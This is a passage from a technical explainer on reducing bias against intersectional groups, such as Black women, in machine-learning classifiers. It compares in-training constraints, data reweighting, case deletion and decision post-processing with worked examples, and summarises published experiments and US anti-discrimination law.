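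The problem is convex, so an algorithm cannot get stuck at a solution that is only the best in its neighbourhood. The loss of logistic regression is bowl-shaped, and because the data stay fixed during training, the covariance is a weighted sum of the entries of θ. Each limit on the covariance therefore cuts off part of the space of possible weights along a flat surface, leaving a region with no dents or holes. Adding limits for race makes more flat cuts, so the problem stays convex. A solution always exists, because setting every weight to zero makes every covariance zero.

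The threshold c needs some care, because q(1 − q) is much smaller for small groups. In the version of Adult that Zafar and colleagues used, women are 32% of the people, and 0.8% have the race value "Other". A threshold of 0.01 would let mean distances differ by 0.05 between men and women, but by 1.3 between "Other" and everyone else. Zafar and colleagues avoid this by first training an unconstrained classifier and recording its covariance c* for each attribute. They then set

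c = a × c*

separately for each attribute, with the same factor a for all of them. At a = 1 the constraints change nothing, at a = 0.5 each difference in mean distance must fall to half its original size or less, and at a = 0 all the differences must disappear. One number thus tightens the gender and race constraints in proportion. If the gender difference starts out four times as large as the race difference, however, its limit stays four times as large until a reaches zero. A developer who wants the same tolerance for both needs two factors.

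Zafar and colleagues tested this on 45,222 people from Adult, constraining gender and five race values together. In the data, 31% of men and 11% of women earn more than $50,000, and the share ranges from 12% to 28% by race. As a approached zero, the selection rates became nearly equal for every group except "Other", with what they call a "modest" loss of accuracy. Only 353 people are in that group, about 250 of them in each training set, and Zafar and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to a poor estimate of the covariance for such a small group. They reported selection rates for each gender and each race but not for combinations, so their results don't show what happened to Black women, for example.

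How the rates become equal depends on the data. On Adult, the constrained classifiers approved fewer men and more women. On a second dataset, which records whether a bank's clients took out a term deposit, the classifiers only withdrew favourable decisions from the age group that had received them at a higher rate, because that lost less accuracy. Zafar and colleagues also offer a version that fixes the permitted loss and minimises the covariance. This version can avoid rejecting chosen people whom the unconstrained classifier approved, but it is less accurate at the same level of fairness.

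### What zero covariance leaves out

Zero covariance with gender and with race does not cover their combination. Suppose four equally large groups have these mean distances:

| | Black | White | Both races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Women | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Both genders | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Men and women have the same mean distance from the boundary, and so do Black and white people, so both constraints hold exactly. But the average Black woman is on the rejected side. This is the fairness gerrymandering that Kearns and colleagues described, measured here by distance.

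A third constraint closes the gap. If one z variable is 1 for women and another is 1 for Black people, their product is 1 only for Black women. The product's covariance with distance compares Black women with everyone else, and it is −0.25 in the table.

When all three covariances are zero, all four mean distances must be equal, whatever the sizes of the groups. The product constraint makes the mean for Black women equal to the mean for the whole population. Women as a whole also have that mean, so white women must too. By the same reasoning, Black men must have it, and therefore so must white men. With two genders and five races, the developer needs nine constraints: one for gender, four for race and four for products. The constraint for women whose race is "Other" is estimated from even fewer people than the one that already failed on Adult.

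Even then, only the mean distances are equal. Suppose four white men have distances of +1, +1, +1 and −3, and four Black women have +3, −1, −1 and −1. Both means are zero, but the classifier approves 75% of the men and 25% of the women. *Fairness-aware Classification* (Zhang, Wu and Wu, 2019) gives a similar example with a gap of 25 percentage points. It also describes a classifier with equal selection rates that the constraint would rule out because its mean distances differ.

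Equal means imply equal selection rates if the distances have the same spread and shape in every group. This can fail when a few people in a group are very far from the boundary. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for the link between covariance and selection rates is only empirical, though lower covariance did go with more equal rates on both of their datasets. Zhang, Wu and Wu derive bounds that guarantee a limit on the real gap when a stand-in like covariance is limited. The covariance method offers less for neural networks, and *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) observes that such stand-ins either approximate the original constraint or do not apply to networks at all.

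### Reductions: a price on each violation

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, work with the selection rates themselves. They turn the constraints into prices and leave the training to any standard algorithm that can give some cases more weight than others. The method goes as follows:

1. Train a classifier without constraints.
2. Compare each group's selection rate with the overall rate. Raise the price of every constraint that the classifier violates by more than the tolerance, and lower the others.
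3. Convert the prices into a surcharge or discount for approving a member of each group, reweight the training cases accordingly and retrain.
4. Repeat until neither new prices nor a new classifier would change the result by more than a small amount.

Suppose that after the first round men and white people have selection rates that are too high. The method adds a surcharge of 0.1 for approving a man and another 0.1 for approving a white person, and gives discounts of the same size for women and non-white people. An ordinary mistake costs 1. Approving a white man who defaults now costs 1.2 and approving one who repays costs 0.2, while rejecting him costs 1 if he would have repaid and nothing if he would have defaulted. The weight of a case is the difference between the costs of the two decisions:

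| | Weight if the person repaid | Weight if the person defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Non-white men | 1 | 1 |
| White women | 1 | 1 |
| Non-white women | 1.2 | 0.8 |

Training therefore puts more weight on approving non-white women who repay and rejecting white men who default when it fits the next classifier. If that classifier can use gender and race, it approves white men when their chance of repaying exceeds 60%, and non-white women when theirs exceeds 40%. Training reaches by trial and correction the same threshold shifts that Yang and colleagues derived.

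Separate penalties for gender and race add up, as in the example, and can leave a gap for Black women. To impose the intersectional constraint, the developer sets a separate penalty for each of the four combinations of gender and race. Agarwal and colleagues did this on the Adult dataset, with race reduced to white and non-white, and removed most of the disparity without much loss of accuracy.

Adding constraints does not slow the method much. For statistical parity, the maximum number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, so going from two groups to four raises it by about a third. The amount of data in each group is a tighter limit. The guarantee on a group's selection rate loosens in inverse proportion to the square root of the group's size, so it is ten times looser for a group of 400 than for a group of 40,000. The tolerance applies to each group's distance from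 a reference rate, so a developer who wants every pair of groups within 5 points of each other would set it to 2.5. *BiMi Sheets* (2025) notes the same factor of two for one software version.

The result is a mixture of the classifiers from all rounds, and each applicant gets a decision from one of them at random. A mixture can satisfy constraints that no single classifier satisfies. If one favours men by 5 points and another favours women by 5 points, using each half the time gives a gap of zero. But two identical applicants may receive different decisions, which a bank or court may find hard to defend. Agarwal and colleagues also tried a grid search, which trains one classifier for each of many combinations of penalty weights and keeps the best. With four groups, the grid has three dimensions for statistical parity and six for equalized odds, which they consider too much computation.

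*A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) extends the method to decisions with more than two outcomes. In *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) extend it to reward models, which score a language model's answers, by training them with penalties for violating fairness constraints. They first tried this on a census task of predicting employment. The statistical parity gap fell from 3.7 to 0.7 points, and accuracy rose from 87.7% to 88.9%, well within the variation between runs. Because the gap was small to begin with, this result is weak evidence of how much accuracy would be lost in closing a large one. Their theoretical guarantee depends on the size of the smallest group, as one would expect from Agarwal and colleagues' result.

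### Adversarial training

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, train two models against each other. The predictor estimates an outcome, such as whether a person has a high income. The adversary receives only the predictor's output and uses it to predict the person's gender. If the adversary can do no better with the output than without it, the output carries no information about gender, and statistical parity holds. For equalized odds, the adversary also receives the true label, so the output helps it only if it contains information about gender that the label does not.

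At each step, the adversary changes its weights to guess better. The predictor then changes its own weights W in the direction that reduces

∇L(predictor) − projection of ∇L(predictor) onto ∇L(adversary) − α × ∇L(adversary)

where each ∇L is the gradient of that model's loss with respect to W. The first term improves the predictions. The second removes any part of that improvement that would also help the adversary, and the third actively makes the adversary's task harder, with a strength set by α.

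They tested the method on Adult with gender as the only protected attribute. Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%, and both error rates became nearly equal:

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 55.1% | 55.4% | 63.3% | 56.5% |
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |

The equal opportunity gap shrank from 8 points to 1, but almost entirely through levelling down. Among people with high incomes, the new predictor correctly identified two more women and 222 fewer men. The main change for women was that the predictor wrongly classified 193 more of those with low incomes as high earners. In lending, that would mean more loans to women who default.

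Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell left the use of several adversaries to future work. One adversary for gender and another for race would miss the same kind of unfairness that two covariance constraints miss. If a classifier approves only Black men and white women, knowing that someone was approved doesn't help either adversary predict that person's gender or race. A single adversary that predicts which of the four groups a person belongs to would detect the unfairness, since approval rules out two of them. The method allows this because the predicted attribute can have any number of values.

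The drawback is that training is unstable. The theory assumes that both models converge and that the adversary's loss has a shape that neural network losses generally lack. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell call the training "hard to get right and often touchy". Their first models tended towards statistical parity even though the training target was equalized odds. The researchers had to increase α gradually while reducing the predictor's step size.

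### The mutual-information penalty

*MIFair* replaces the adversary with a direct calculation. It adds a penalty to the training loss:

loss + η × I(A; Ŷ)

I(A; Ŷ) is the mutual information between a person's group, A, and the prediction, Ŷ, and η sets the strength of the penalty. Because A combines all the attributes, the penalty covers intersectional groups. For equal opportunity, the developer computes the mutual information only among truly positive cases.

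As with the covariance method, the penalty can be zero even when the classifier approves groups at different rates. To keep the penalty smooth, *MIFair* averages the predicted probabilities in each group instead of counting decisions. Suppose every white man has a 60% probability of a favourable label, while six out of ten Black women have 100% and the rest have 0%. Both averages are 60%, so the penalty is zero, but at a threshold of 50% the classifier approves all of the men and 60% of the women.

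One experiment on Adult protected sex and race together, with 20 groups. The table shows the average distance between a group's selection rate and the overall rate, calculated from the reported sum over all groups:

| Strength of penalty, as a share of the maximum | Accuracy | Accuracy cost | Average distance from overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.6% | 0 | 5.5 points |
| 0.5 | 83.4% | 1.2 points | 3.1 |
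| 0.75 | 82.7% | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| 0.9 | 78.8% | 5.8 | 1.0 |

Halving the disparity lowered accuracy by about 2 points, and removing most of the rest lowered it by another 4. This agrees with the earlier result that accuracy falls fastest as a gap approaches zero.

A second experiment on Adult combined sex, race and relationship status into eight groups. A moderate penalty brought the statistical parity gap between every pair of groups below 20 percentage points. *MIFair* cites this as a commonly accepted limit, but it is lenient for Adult, where it could allow a classifier to select 35% of one group and 15% of another. Equal opportunity was harder to achieve, particularly for non-white groups, because the penalty could use only cases whose true label was positive. When the penalty targeted equal accuracy across groups instead, some equal opportunity gaps widened.

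*MIFair* also works on images. The researchers trained a network to recognise hair colour in CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity photographs, with sex and the label "chubby" as protected attributes. The strongest penalty reduced the mutual information by 96% and accuracy by 9.1%.

The mutual information must be estimated from a batch that contains enough people from every group. In a batch of 250 people, a group that makes up 2% of the data has about five members, too few for a useful estimate. For the eight-group experiment, the researchers used all 33,916 training records as one batch, which is practical only for small models.

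### Mixed-integer optimisation

*Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* constrains the classifier's decisions directly. Mixed-integer optimisation is a method for problems where some unknowns must be whole numbers. Each training case has an unknown that is 1 if the classifier approves the person and 0 if it does not. A group's selection rate is the sum of these unknowns divided by the size of the group, so a limit on the gap in selection rates is an exact linear constraint. However, the problem is no longer convex and can take a very long time to solve.

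With many attributes there would be millions of constraints, so the method adds them only when it needs them:

1. The solver finds a classifier that satisfies the constraints added so far.
2. A second search looks for a subgroup whose gap exceeds the tolerance.
3. If the search finds one, the solver adds a constraint for that subgroup and continues.

The researchers trained linear classifiers on five prediction tasks from the 2018 US census survey of California, with 10,000 people for training and 10,000 for testing each time. They limited the size-weighted gap in false positive rates, usually to 0.01. Very few subgroups ever needed a constraint:

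| Task | Protected attributes | Possible subgroups | Average number of constraints added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 4 | 1,229 | 3.8 |
| Public health coverage | 12 | 56 million | 9.9 |
| Moving home | 11 | 12 million | 0.8 |
| Employment | 11 | 18 million | 22.5 |
| Travel time to work | 6 | 47,339 | 5.0 |

On the training data, the classifiers met the limit almost exactly. On the test data, the largest violation was usually above the limit, but less than 1.5 times the limit and well below the unconstrained classifier's largest violation. The researchers describe the loss of accuracy as modest, and negligible on some tasks.

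Weighting by size makes the limit loose for small groups. If Black women whose true label is negative make up 3% of the data, their false positive rate can differ from the average by 33 percentage points. A developer concerned only with gender and race can do better, because four groups need only eight linear constraints, two for each group, and the developer can include them all from the start without weighting them by size.

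The method is slow, which limits it to simple models and modest amounts of data. The researchers allowed up to four hours of computing time for each classifier. When they tried classifiers made of three logical rules instead of a weighted sum, the solver sometimes failed to find a good one in that time.

### Choosing a method

Developers do not need any of these methods if no classifier using their features could have a gap larger than the tolerance. Zhang, Wu and Wu show how to calculate the largest possible gap, provided that the protected attribute is not among the features. The classifier with that gap approves everyone whose features make them more likely than average to be, for example, a man. In their illustration, 51% of male and 48% of female applicants to a university have high grades, so no rule based on grades alone can have a gap of more than 3 points. A developer can repeat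 the calculation for each pair of gender and race groups.

Otherwise, the choice depends mostly on the kind of model and on what the method limits:

| Method | What it limits during training | Suitable models | How to cover Black women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance | Differences in mean distance to the boundary | Logistic regression and similar | Add a constraint on the product |
| Reductions | Selection or error rates of a random mixture | Any that accepts weighted cases | Give each of the four groups a price |
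| Adversarial | What a second model can infer from the output | Neural networks and similar | Have one adversary guess the combined group |
| Mutual information | Dependence between group and predicted probability | Neural networks and similar | Combine the attributes, as the method does by default |
| Mixed-integer | The decisions themselves | Linear classifiers and short rules | Constrain all four groups |

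For gender and race, the reductions method with a separate penalty for each of the four groups is a sensible default. It limits the rates the developer cares about and works with the model already in use. An organisation that cannot accept randomised decisions can pick one classifier from the mixture, but it must then measure that classifier's gaps separately, because the guarantee applies only to the mixture.

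The covariance method is the quickest to run and good enough for a first attempt with logistic regression. For a neural network, the mutual-information penalty is easier to manage than an adversary if the batches can be large. Mixed-integer optimisation is most attractive when the dataset is small and the classifier must be simple enough for people to read. In the experiments on census data, a small penalty for complexity removed about half of the features from the linear classifiers, usually with little change in accuracy.

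### Signs of failure

The most common failure is that a constraint holds on the training data but not on the test data. Some of this is unavoidable. If training makes the selection rates of four groups of 200 people exactly equal, the true rates may still differ by about 6 points, by the calculation in the section on auditing. A test set of the same size adds more noise, so a gap of 8 points on the test data would be unsurprising.

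The actual selection rates on the training data help to find the cause. If they are equal there but unequal on the test data, the groups are too small or the model is too flexible. More data or a stricter training tolerance, chosen on a separate validation set, would help. *FIFA* (2022) modifies the reductions method so that fairness carries over better to new cases when the data are imbalanced. If the rates are already unequal on the training data even though the constraint holds, the stand-in is the cause. More data will not fix that, and the developer should switch to a method that constrains the decisions themselves.

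A classifier can also satisfy the constraints by hardly distinguishing between people. Approving everyone or no one makes every gap in selection and error rates zero, and all five methods allow it. On Adult, accuracy can hide the problem, because always predicting a low income is about 75% accurate. *MIFair* compares its results with those of an older method that estimates selection rates with smooth curves. At a medium setting, the older method almost eliminated the disparity and was 76.0% accurate. At the strongest setting, its accuracy was 60.2%, so always predicting a low income would have been fairer and more accurate.

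The developer should compare the constrained classifier with one that gives everybody the more common label, and check the constrained classifier's overall selection rate, F1 and MCC. If the selection rate is close to 0% or 100%, or the MCC is close to zero, the small gap between groups means very little.

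## Changing the data or the decisions instead

A developer who would rather leave the training algorithm alone can change the data before training or the decisions afterwards.

### Reweighting

Kamiran and Calders devised the standard way of changing the data. It keeps every record and every label but makes some cases count more than others in training. The weight of a case depends on its group and its label:

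weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label)

The numerator is how common the combination would be if group and label were independent, and the denominator is how common it actually is. In the running example of four groups of 100 people, 35% would repay a loan. If group and label were independent, non-white women who repay would make up 0.25 × 0.35 = 8.75% of the data. They actually make up 20 of the 400 cases, or 5%, so each of them gets a weight of 8.75 / 5 = 1.75.

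| | Weight if repaid | Weight if defaulted | Weighted repaid | Weighted defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.70 | 1.30 | 50 × 0.70 = 35 | 50 × 1.30 = 65 |
| Non-white men | 0.88 | 1.08 | 40 × 0.88 = 35 | 60 × 1.08 = 65 |
| White women | 1.17 | 0.93 | 30 × 1.17 = 35 | 70 × 0.93 = 65 |
| Non-white women | 1.75 | 0.81 | 20 × 1.75 = 35 | 80 × 0.81 = 65 |

The weighted base rate is now 35% in every group, and therefore also for each gender and each race.

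Equal base rates in the training data do not guarantee equal selection rates. Suppose the classifier can use gender and race and estimates each applicant's chance of repaying, p, correctly. After reweighting, it approves an applicant when

p > weight if defaulted / (weight if repaid + weight if defaulted)

This gives thresholds of 65% for white men, 55% for non-white men, 44% for white women and 32% for non-white women. The base rates determine how far reweighting shifts each threshold, and unlike the reductions method, reweighting includes no check that these shifts close the gap.

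If the classifier predicts perfectly, every p is 0 or 1, so the new thresholds change no decisions and the selection rates stay at 50%, 40%, 30% and 20%. In the earlier example with uncertain predictions, where each group had ten people with p = 0.6 and ten with p = 0.4, reweighting produces rates of 40%, 40%, 30% and 30%. The race gap disappears, the gender gap falls from 20 points to 10, and accuracy falls by 1 point.

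### Who loses when the data are reweighted

Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, simulated two groups of patients in six scenarios, with 3,000 datasets of 10,000 people for each scenario. The classifier had to find patients with an illness, so a false negative was an ill patient it missed. In one scenario, the minority group made up 20% of the patients and had a higher base rate of illness than the majority, 13.5% against 10%.

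Reweighting reduced the gap in miss rates there from 10.3 points to 2.1. But about three quarters of that reduction came from missing more minority patients, whose miss rate rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, or 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members of the group. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy and the gap would not have noticed this levelling down.

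The harm falls on small groups because the overall base rate is close to the majority's, so the majority's threshold hardly moves while the minority's moves a long way. When the group with the higher base rate was the majority, its miss rate rose by only 2 points. The pattern held for all six kinds of classifier, though a decision tree that started with almost no gap in miss rates ended up with a gap of 4.3 points.

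Ionescu and colleagues did not test intersectional groups, but they expect larger effects where groups are small and weights are extreme. If only one of ten people in a group has a positive label and the overall base rate is 35%, that person gets a weight of 3.5. Whether the shift does harm depends on how accurate the labels are. If doctors screen one group less for a condition and so diagnose it less often, the records understate that group's base rate, and reweighting may partly correct the error.

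### Reweighting for one attribute after the other

Chen and colleagues warn that weights for a second attribute can undermine the weights for the first. In the running example, reweighting by gender alone gives men and women the same weighted base rate of 35%. If the bank then replaces the gender weights with race weights calculated from the original data, the gender gap returns to 20 points.

The bank could calculate the race weights on data already weighted for gender, then multiply the two sets of weights. With four equal groups, this leaves a gender gap of only 0.4 points. It works less well when gender and race are correlated. Suppose the 400 applicants include 160 white men, 160 non-white women and 40 people in each of the other two groups, with the same base rates as before. The gender gap starts at 26 points and the gender weights close it. The race weights then give more weight to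 non-white people who repay, most of whom are women, and this opens a gap of 4 points in favour of women.

Reweighting by all four groups at once avoids the problem, but correcting several attributes together may not help each of them. *FairReweighing* (2025) adapts the method to numerical predictions and applies it to US communities, with their Black, white and Asian population shares as protected attributes. This greatly reduced disparities for the Black and white shares but performed worse on the Asian share, which had shown no disparity before. The researchers suggest that compensating for the other two may have introduced a slight bias.

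### Deleting cases with FairDo

In *Measuring and Mitigating Bias for Tabular Datasets with Multiple Protected Attributes*, Duong and Conrad applied a program called FairDo to several attributes at once. FairDo removes cases from the training data instead of weighting them. The developer chooses a measure of disparity, and a genetic algorithm looks for the subset of the data that minimises it. The algorithm starts with 200 candidate subsets, then combines and alters the best ones over 400 generations.

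Deleting cases wastes data. Giving all four groups in the running example a base rate of 30% means dropping 29 white men and 14 non-white men who would repay, and 33 non-white women who would default. That is 76 of 400 cases, and other shared base rates require dropping at least as many.

Duong and Conrad tried FairDo on three datasets, once with each attribute treated separately and once with all of them combined. Bank is the term-deposit dataset that Zafar and colleagues also used. The table shows the gaps in the training labels, averaged over ten runs:

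| Dataset and attributes | Separate: before | Separate: after | Combined: before | Combined: after | Combined groups left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (race, sex) | 20 points | 13 points | 31 points | 16 points | 10 of 10 |
| Bank (job, marital status) | 24 | 5 | 33 | 15 | 46.2 of 48 |
| COMPAS (race, sex, age) | 30 | 5 | 100 | 17 | 28.8 of 34 |

The 28% average reduction in discrimination reported for FairDo is the mean of six drops measured in percentage points. One of them, the 83-point drop on COMPAS, accounts for half the total, and the other five average 17 points. A gap of 100 points means that everyone in one group had the favourable label and nobody in another did, which usually happens only in very small groups. FairDo reduced that gap partly by deleting about five groups. The measure compares only the groups that remain, so deleting a badly treated group counts as an improvement.

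Duong and Conrad then trained four kinds of classifier on the reduced data and tested them on unchanged data. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, and it fell by 1% to 3%. A random forest trained on Bank, for example, had a combined gap of 15 points instead of 38, and its AUROC fell by 2%. The original classifiers scored only about 0.6 to 0.8, where 0.5 is chance, so they had limited performance to lose. AUROC also ignores the threshold used to make decisions, so these results don't show how the accuracy of the actual decisions changed.

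### A threshold or a random change for each group

Morina and colleagues leave the trained classifier as it is and adjust its decisions separately for each intersectional group. Each group has three settings:

- a score threshold;
- the probability of keeping an approval;
- the probability of turning a rejection into an approval.

If the developer sees only yes-or-no decisions, the two probabilities are all there is to adjust. A group's new true positive rate is then

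new TPR = P(keep approval) × TPR + P(reverse rejection) × (1 − TPR)

and the same formula holds for the false positive rate. Because both rates are linear in the probabilities, a linear programme can quickly find the settings that meet the fairness limits with the fewest expected errors.

An example shows why scores are worth having. A bank considers 100 white men, of whom 50 would repay, and 100 non-white women, of whom 20 would. It approves 45 of the 50 men who would repay and 14 of the 20 women, so the TPRs are 90% and 70%. The FPR is 10% in both groups. Of the 78 women it rejects, ten have p = 0.4. The bank can close the equal opportunity gap in three ways:

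| Change | TPR in both groups | Effect on people who would repay | Effect on people who would default | Extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve two thirds of the rejected women at random | 90% | 4 more approved | 48 more approved | 44 |
| Reject two ninths of the approved men at random | 70% | 10 fewer approved | 1 fewer approved | 9 |
| Lower the women's threshold to admit those with p = 0.4 | 90% | 4 more approved | 6 more approved | 2 |

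Without scores, the linear programme would return the second row, which is pure levelling down. If the bank has scores, it can instead approve the most promising of the rejected women. This raises women's FPR to 17.5%, so the result satisfies equal opportunity but not equalized odds.

Morina and colleagues tested the adjustments on the Adult classifier they had audited, with 20 groups. They required ε for equalized odds to be at most 2.15, down from about 8.1 for false positive rates. Random changes alone met the limit and lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 points, while thresholds alone lowered it by 1.2 points. Thresholds may have done worse because a threshold can produce only a few different rates in a small group. Choosing thresholds without regard to fairness and then adding random changes left accuracy almost the same.

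These small losses are weak evidence that the classifier could be made fair without losing much accuracy. An ε of 2.15 still allows one group's false positive rate to be 8.6 times another's. Morina and colleagues also measured the results on the data they had used to choose the settings, so new cases might show larger gaps. For one small group, the classifier was wrong more often than right, so reversing its decisions improved accuracy.

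With randomness, as with the reductions method, identical applicants can receive different decisions. Thresholds avoid this, but if the limit is very strict, the only thresholds that meet it may approve everyone or no one.

### Moving scores to a common distribution

Hu, Ratz and Charpentier, in *A Sequentially Fair Mechanism for Multiple Sensitive Attributes*, a paper for the AAAI conference in 2024, change the scores and leave the threshold alone. Their method handles one attribute at a time:

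1. Find the applicant's rank among people of the same gender, for example the 80th percentile of women.
2. Look up the scores at that percentile for women and for men, and average them, weighted by each gender's share of the population.
3. Replace the applicant's score with this average.
4. Repeat the procedure for race, starting from the new scores.

If the 80th percentile score is 0.5 for women and 0.7 for men, and half the applicants are women, everyone at the 80th percentile of their own group gets 0.6. Doing this at every percentile gives men and women the same distribution of scores, so any threshold the bank picks selects them at the same rate. Mathematicians call the common distribution a Wasserstein barycentre. It moves the scores least, measured by squared distance, and so adds the least squared error to the predictions.

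Suppose that the average scores of four equal groups match the base rates in the running example, and that scores are spread around the average in the same way in each group:

| | White men | Non-white men | White women | Non-white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original average score | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Gender corrected | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Race corrected | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
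| Both corrected, in either order | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The order of the corrections doesn't affect the final scores here, but it matters if the bank stops after the first one. Correcting for race alone lowers white women's scores from 0.30 to 0.25, although women already have lower scores than men. Hu and colleagues found that correcting for race alone also disadvantaged white women in predictions of income from US census data.

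### Does the order matter?

Hu and colleagues state that the final scores are the same whichever attribute is handled first. The 2023 version of *A Sequentially Fair Mechanism for Multiple Sensitive Attributes* gives the full proof, which relies on the distribution of scores in each combination of gender and race. The formula they use in practice ranks people by one attribute at a time, and with that formula the order can change the final scores.

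Suppose 40% of applicants are white men, 40% are non-white women, 10% are white women and 10% are non-white men. Scores are all very close to 0.5 for white men, 0.4 for non-white men, 0.3 for white women and 0.2 for non-white women. Correcting for gender and then race leaves women's average score 0.02 above men's. Correcting for race and then gender leaves non-white people's average score 0.04 above white people's. As with reweighting, the second correction equalizes scores for its own attribute but disturbs the first correction.

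The one-attribute formula also does not correct fairness gerrymandering. If only Black men and white women get high scores, the score distributions already match by gender and by race, so the formula leaves the scores unchanged.

The bank can protect intersectional groups by treating the combination of gender and race as one attribute with four values. Fernandes Machado, Grondin and colleagues (2025), who describe software for the sequential method in *EquiPy*, object that the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of attributes combined, while the dataset stays the same size. This matters little for gender and race alone.

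### Partial fairness and the experimental results

Combining the attributes also gives up a useful option, which is to correct one attribute more fully than another. In the sequential method, the developer sets a number between 0 and 1 for each attribute, and the new score is

(1 − setting) × corrected score + setting × original score

A setting of 0 corrects the disparity in that attribute completely, and a setting of 0.2 leaves a fifth of it. (Hu and colleagues call the setting ε, but it is unrelated to the ε of differential fairness.) In the income data, they chose the settings for gender and race so that correcting for race left women's average predicted income unchanged.

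Their main experiment used data on 600,041 people from ten southern and western US states to predict who earned more than $50,000. The table compares the sequential method with the reductions method, with both protecting gender and race. The unfairness measure is the sum of two differences. The first is the largest difference between any gender's score distribution and the population's, and the second is the largest such difference for any race.

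| | F1 | Unfairness | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.753 | 0.354 | – |
| Sequential transport | 0.730 | 0.009 | 11 |
| Reductions | 0.730 | 0.207 | 355 |

Correcting a single attribute with the sequential method gave an F1 of 0.737, so correcting the second lowered F1 by only another 0.007. But the comparison favours the sequential method, because the unfairness score measures the differences that this method removes. The score also adds up single-attribute gaps, so it doesn't show how non-white women fared.

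On the Adult dataset, the sequential method had less unfairness than reductions (0.04 against 0.08) and a slightly lower F1 (0.94 against 0.95). It did poorly on a dataset of 4,464 cases with ten protected attributes, where unfairness was still 1.05 after correction. In a simulation with three attributes, correcting two of them increased unfairness on the third.

### What each method needs

The practical differences lie in the data that a developer must have and in whether the classifier may know an applicant's gender and race:

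| Method | Data needed to set it up | Gender and race at decision time | Problem with small groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Labelled training data with gender and race | Not needed | A few people get very large weights |
| FairDo | Labelled training data with gender and race | Not needed | The algorithm may delete a whole group |
| Group thresholds | Scores, labels, gender and race | Needed | Few different rates are possible |
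| Random changes | Decisions, labels, gender and race | Needed | Estimated error rates are unreliable |
| Sequential transport | Scores, gender and race, but no labels | Needed | Score distributions are hard to estimate |

A bank that buys its classifier from a supplier cannot retrain it, which rules out reweighting and FairDo. If the bank also has no repayment records to use as labels, it can still use sequential transport, but it can aim only for statistical parity.

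All the methods that adjust decisions depend on accurate estimates for each group. With 200 people in a group, the estimated share above a given score has a margin of error of up to 7 percentage points, so thresholds that produce equal selection rates in the sample can produce noticeably different rates among new applicants.

Reweighting and FairDo can produce a classifier that never receives an applicant's gender or race. The correction then works only through features correlated with them, and Ionescu and colleagues note that its effect on each group becomes harder to predict.

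### Disparate treatment in US law

Using gender or race at decision time creates a legal problem in the United States. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute, whereas disparate impact, the doctrine behind the four-fifths rule, concerns neutral rules with unequal results. Suppose a bank sets a threshold of 60% for men and 40% for women. A man who scores 50% is rejected because of his gender, since a woman with the same score would be approved, and this is true even if the bank's aim is to reduce a disparity. Random changes and sequential transport raise the same problem, because both treat people with identical scores differently according to their group.

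The Civil Rights Act of 1991 added a provision to Title VII that forbids employers to adjust employment test scores, or use different cut-off scores, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Group-specific thresholds for job applicants closely fit that description. In lending, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination by race or sex, and its implementing regulation generally bars lenders from considering either when assessing applicants.

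A classifier that uses gender and race only in training is easier to defend because it applies the same rule to every applicant, but it still carries some legal risk. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven had thrown out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had outscored minority candidates. The Supreme Court ruled against the city because it lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. Someone rejected by a reweighted classifier could argue that the developer also changed the outcome because of race. The developer could reply that it made the change before anyone applied, whereas New Haven threw out the results after the firefighters had taken the exam.

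## What happens with one constraint active, and with both

In the running example, a bank that closed its gender gap could close the race gap too, leave it unchanged or triple it, depending on whose decisions it changed. *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, which Chen, Zhang, Sarro and Harman presented at the software engineering conference ICSE in 2024, examines what happens on real data. (The figures below come from the third version of the paper, whose results for accuracy and related measures differ from those in the first.)

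Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested eleven methods on five datasets. Two are Adult and COMPAS. The third, Default, covers 30,000 credit card clients and is used to predict who will default. The other two come from the 2015 and 2016 editions of a US survey of medical care, with almost 16,000 people each, and are used to predict how much healthcare people use. The protected attributes are sex and race, except in Default, where they are sex and age.

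They trained logistic regression models, random forests, support vector machines and neural networks on each dataset. They measured the statistical parity gap, the equal opportunity gap and the average odds gap, which is the mean of the gaps in true and false positive rates. They ran every experiment 20 times and compared the averages.

### One attribute targeted

Each dataset provides two tasks, such as reducing unfairness by sex on Adult and reducing it by race. Ten tasks, four kinds of model and three measures make 120 scenarios for each method. The table shows how often the gap widened on the attribute the method was not targeting.

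| Method | How it works | Other gap widened | Widened with a large effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds processing | Changes decisions to equalize error rates | 22.5% | 3.3% |
| MAAT | Combines a model trained for accuracy with one trained for fairness | 29.2% | 4.2% |
| Calibrated equalized odds | Changes decisions while keeping the scores calibrated | 37.5% | 4.2% |
| Reweighting | Changes the weights of training cases | 49.2% | 2.5% |
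| FairMask | Replaces a person's recorded attribute with a prediction from other features | 50.0% | 18.3% |
| Disparate impact remover | Changes features to make them less dependent on the attribute | 54.2% | 1.7% |
| Adversarial training | Trains the model against an adversary | 64.2% | 40.0% |
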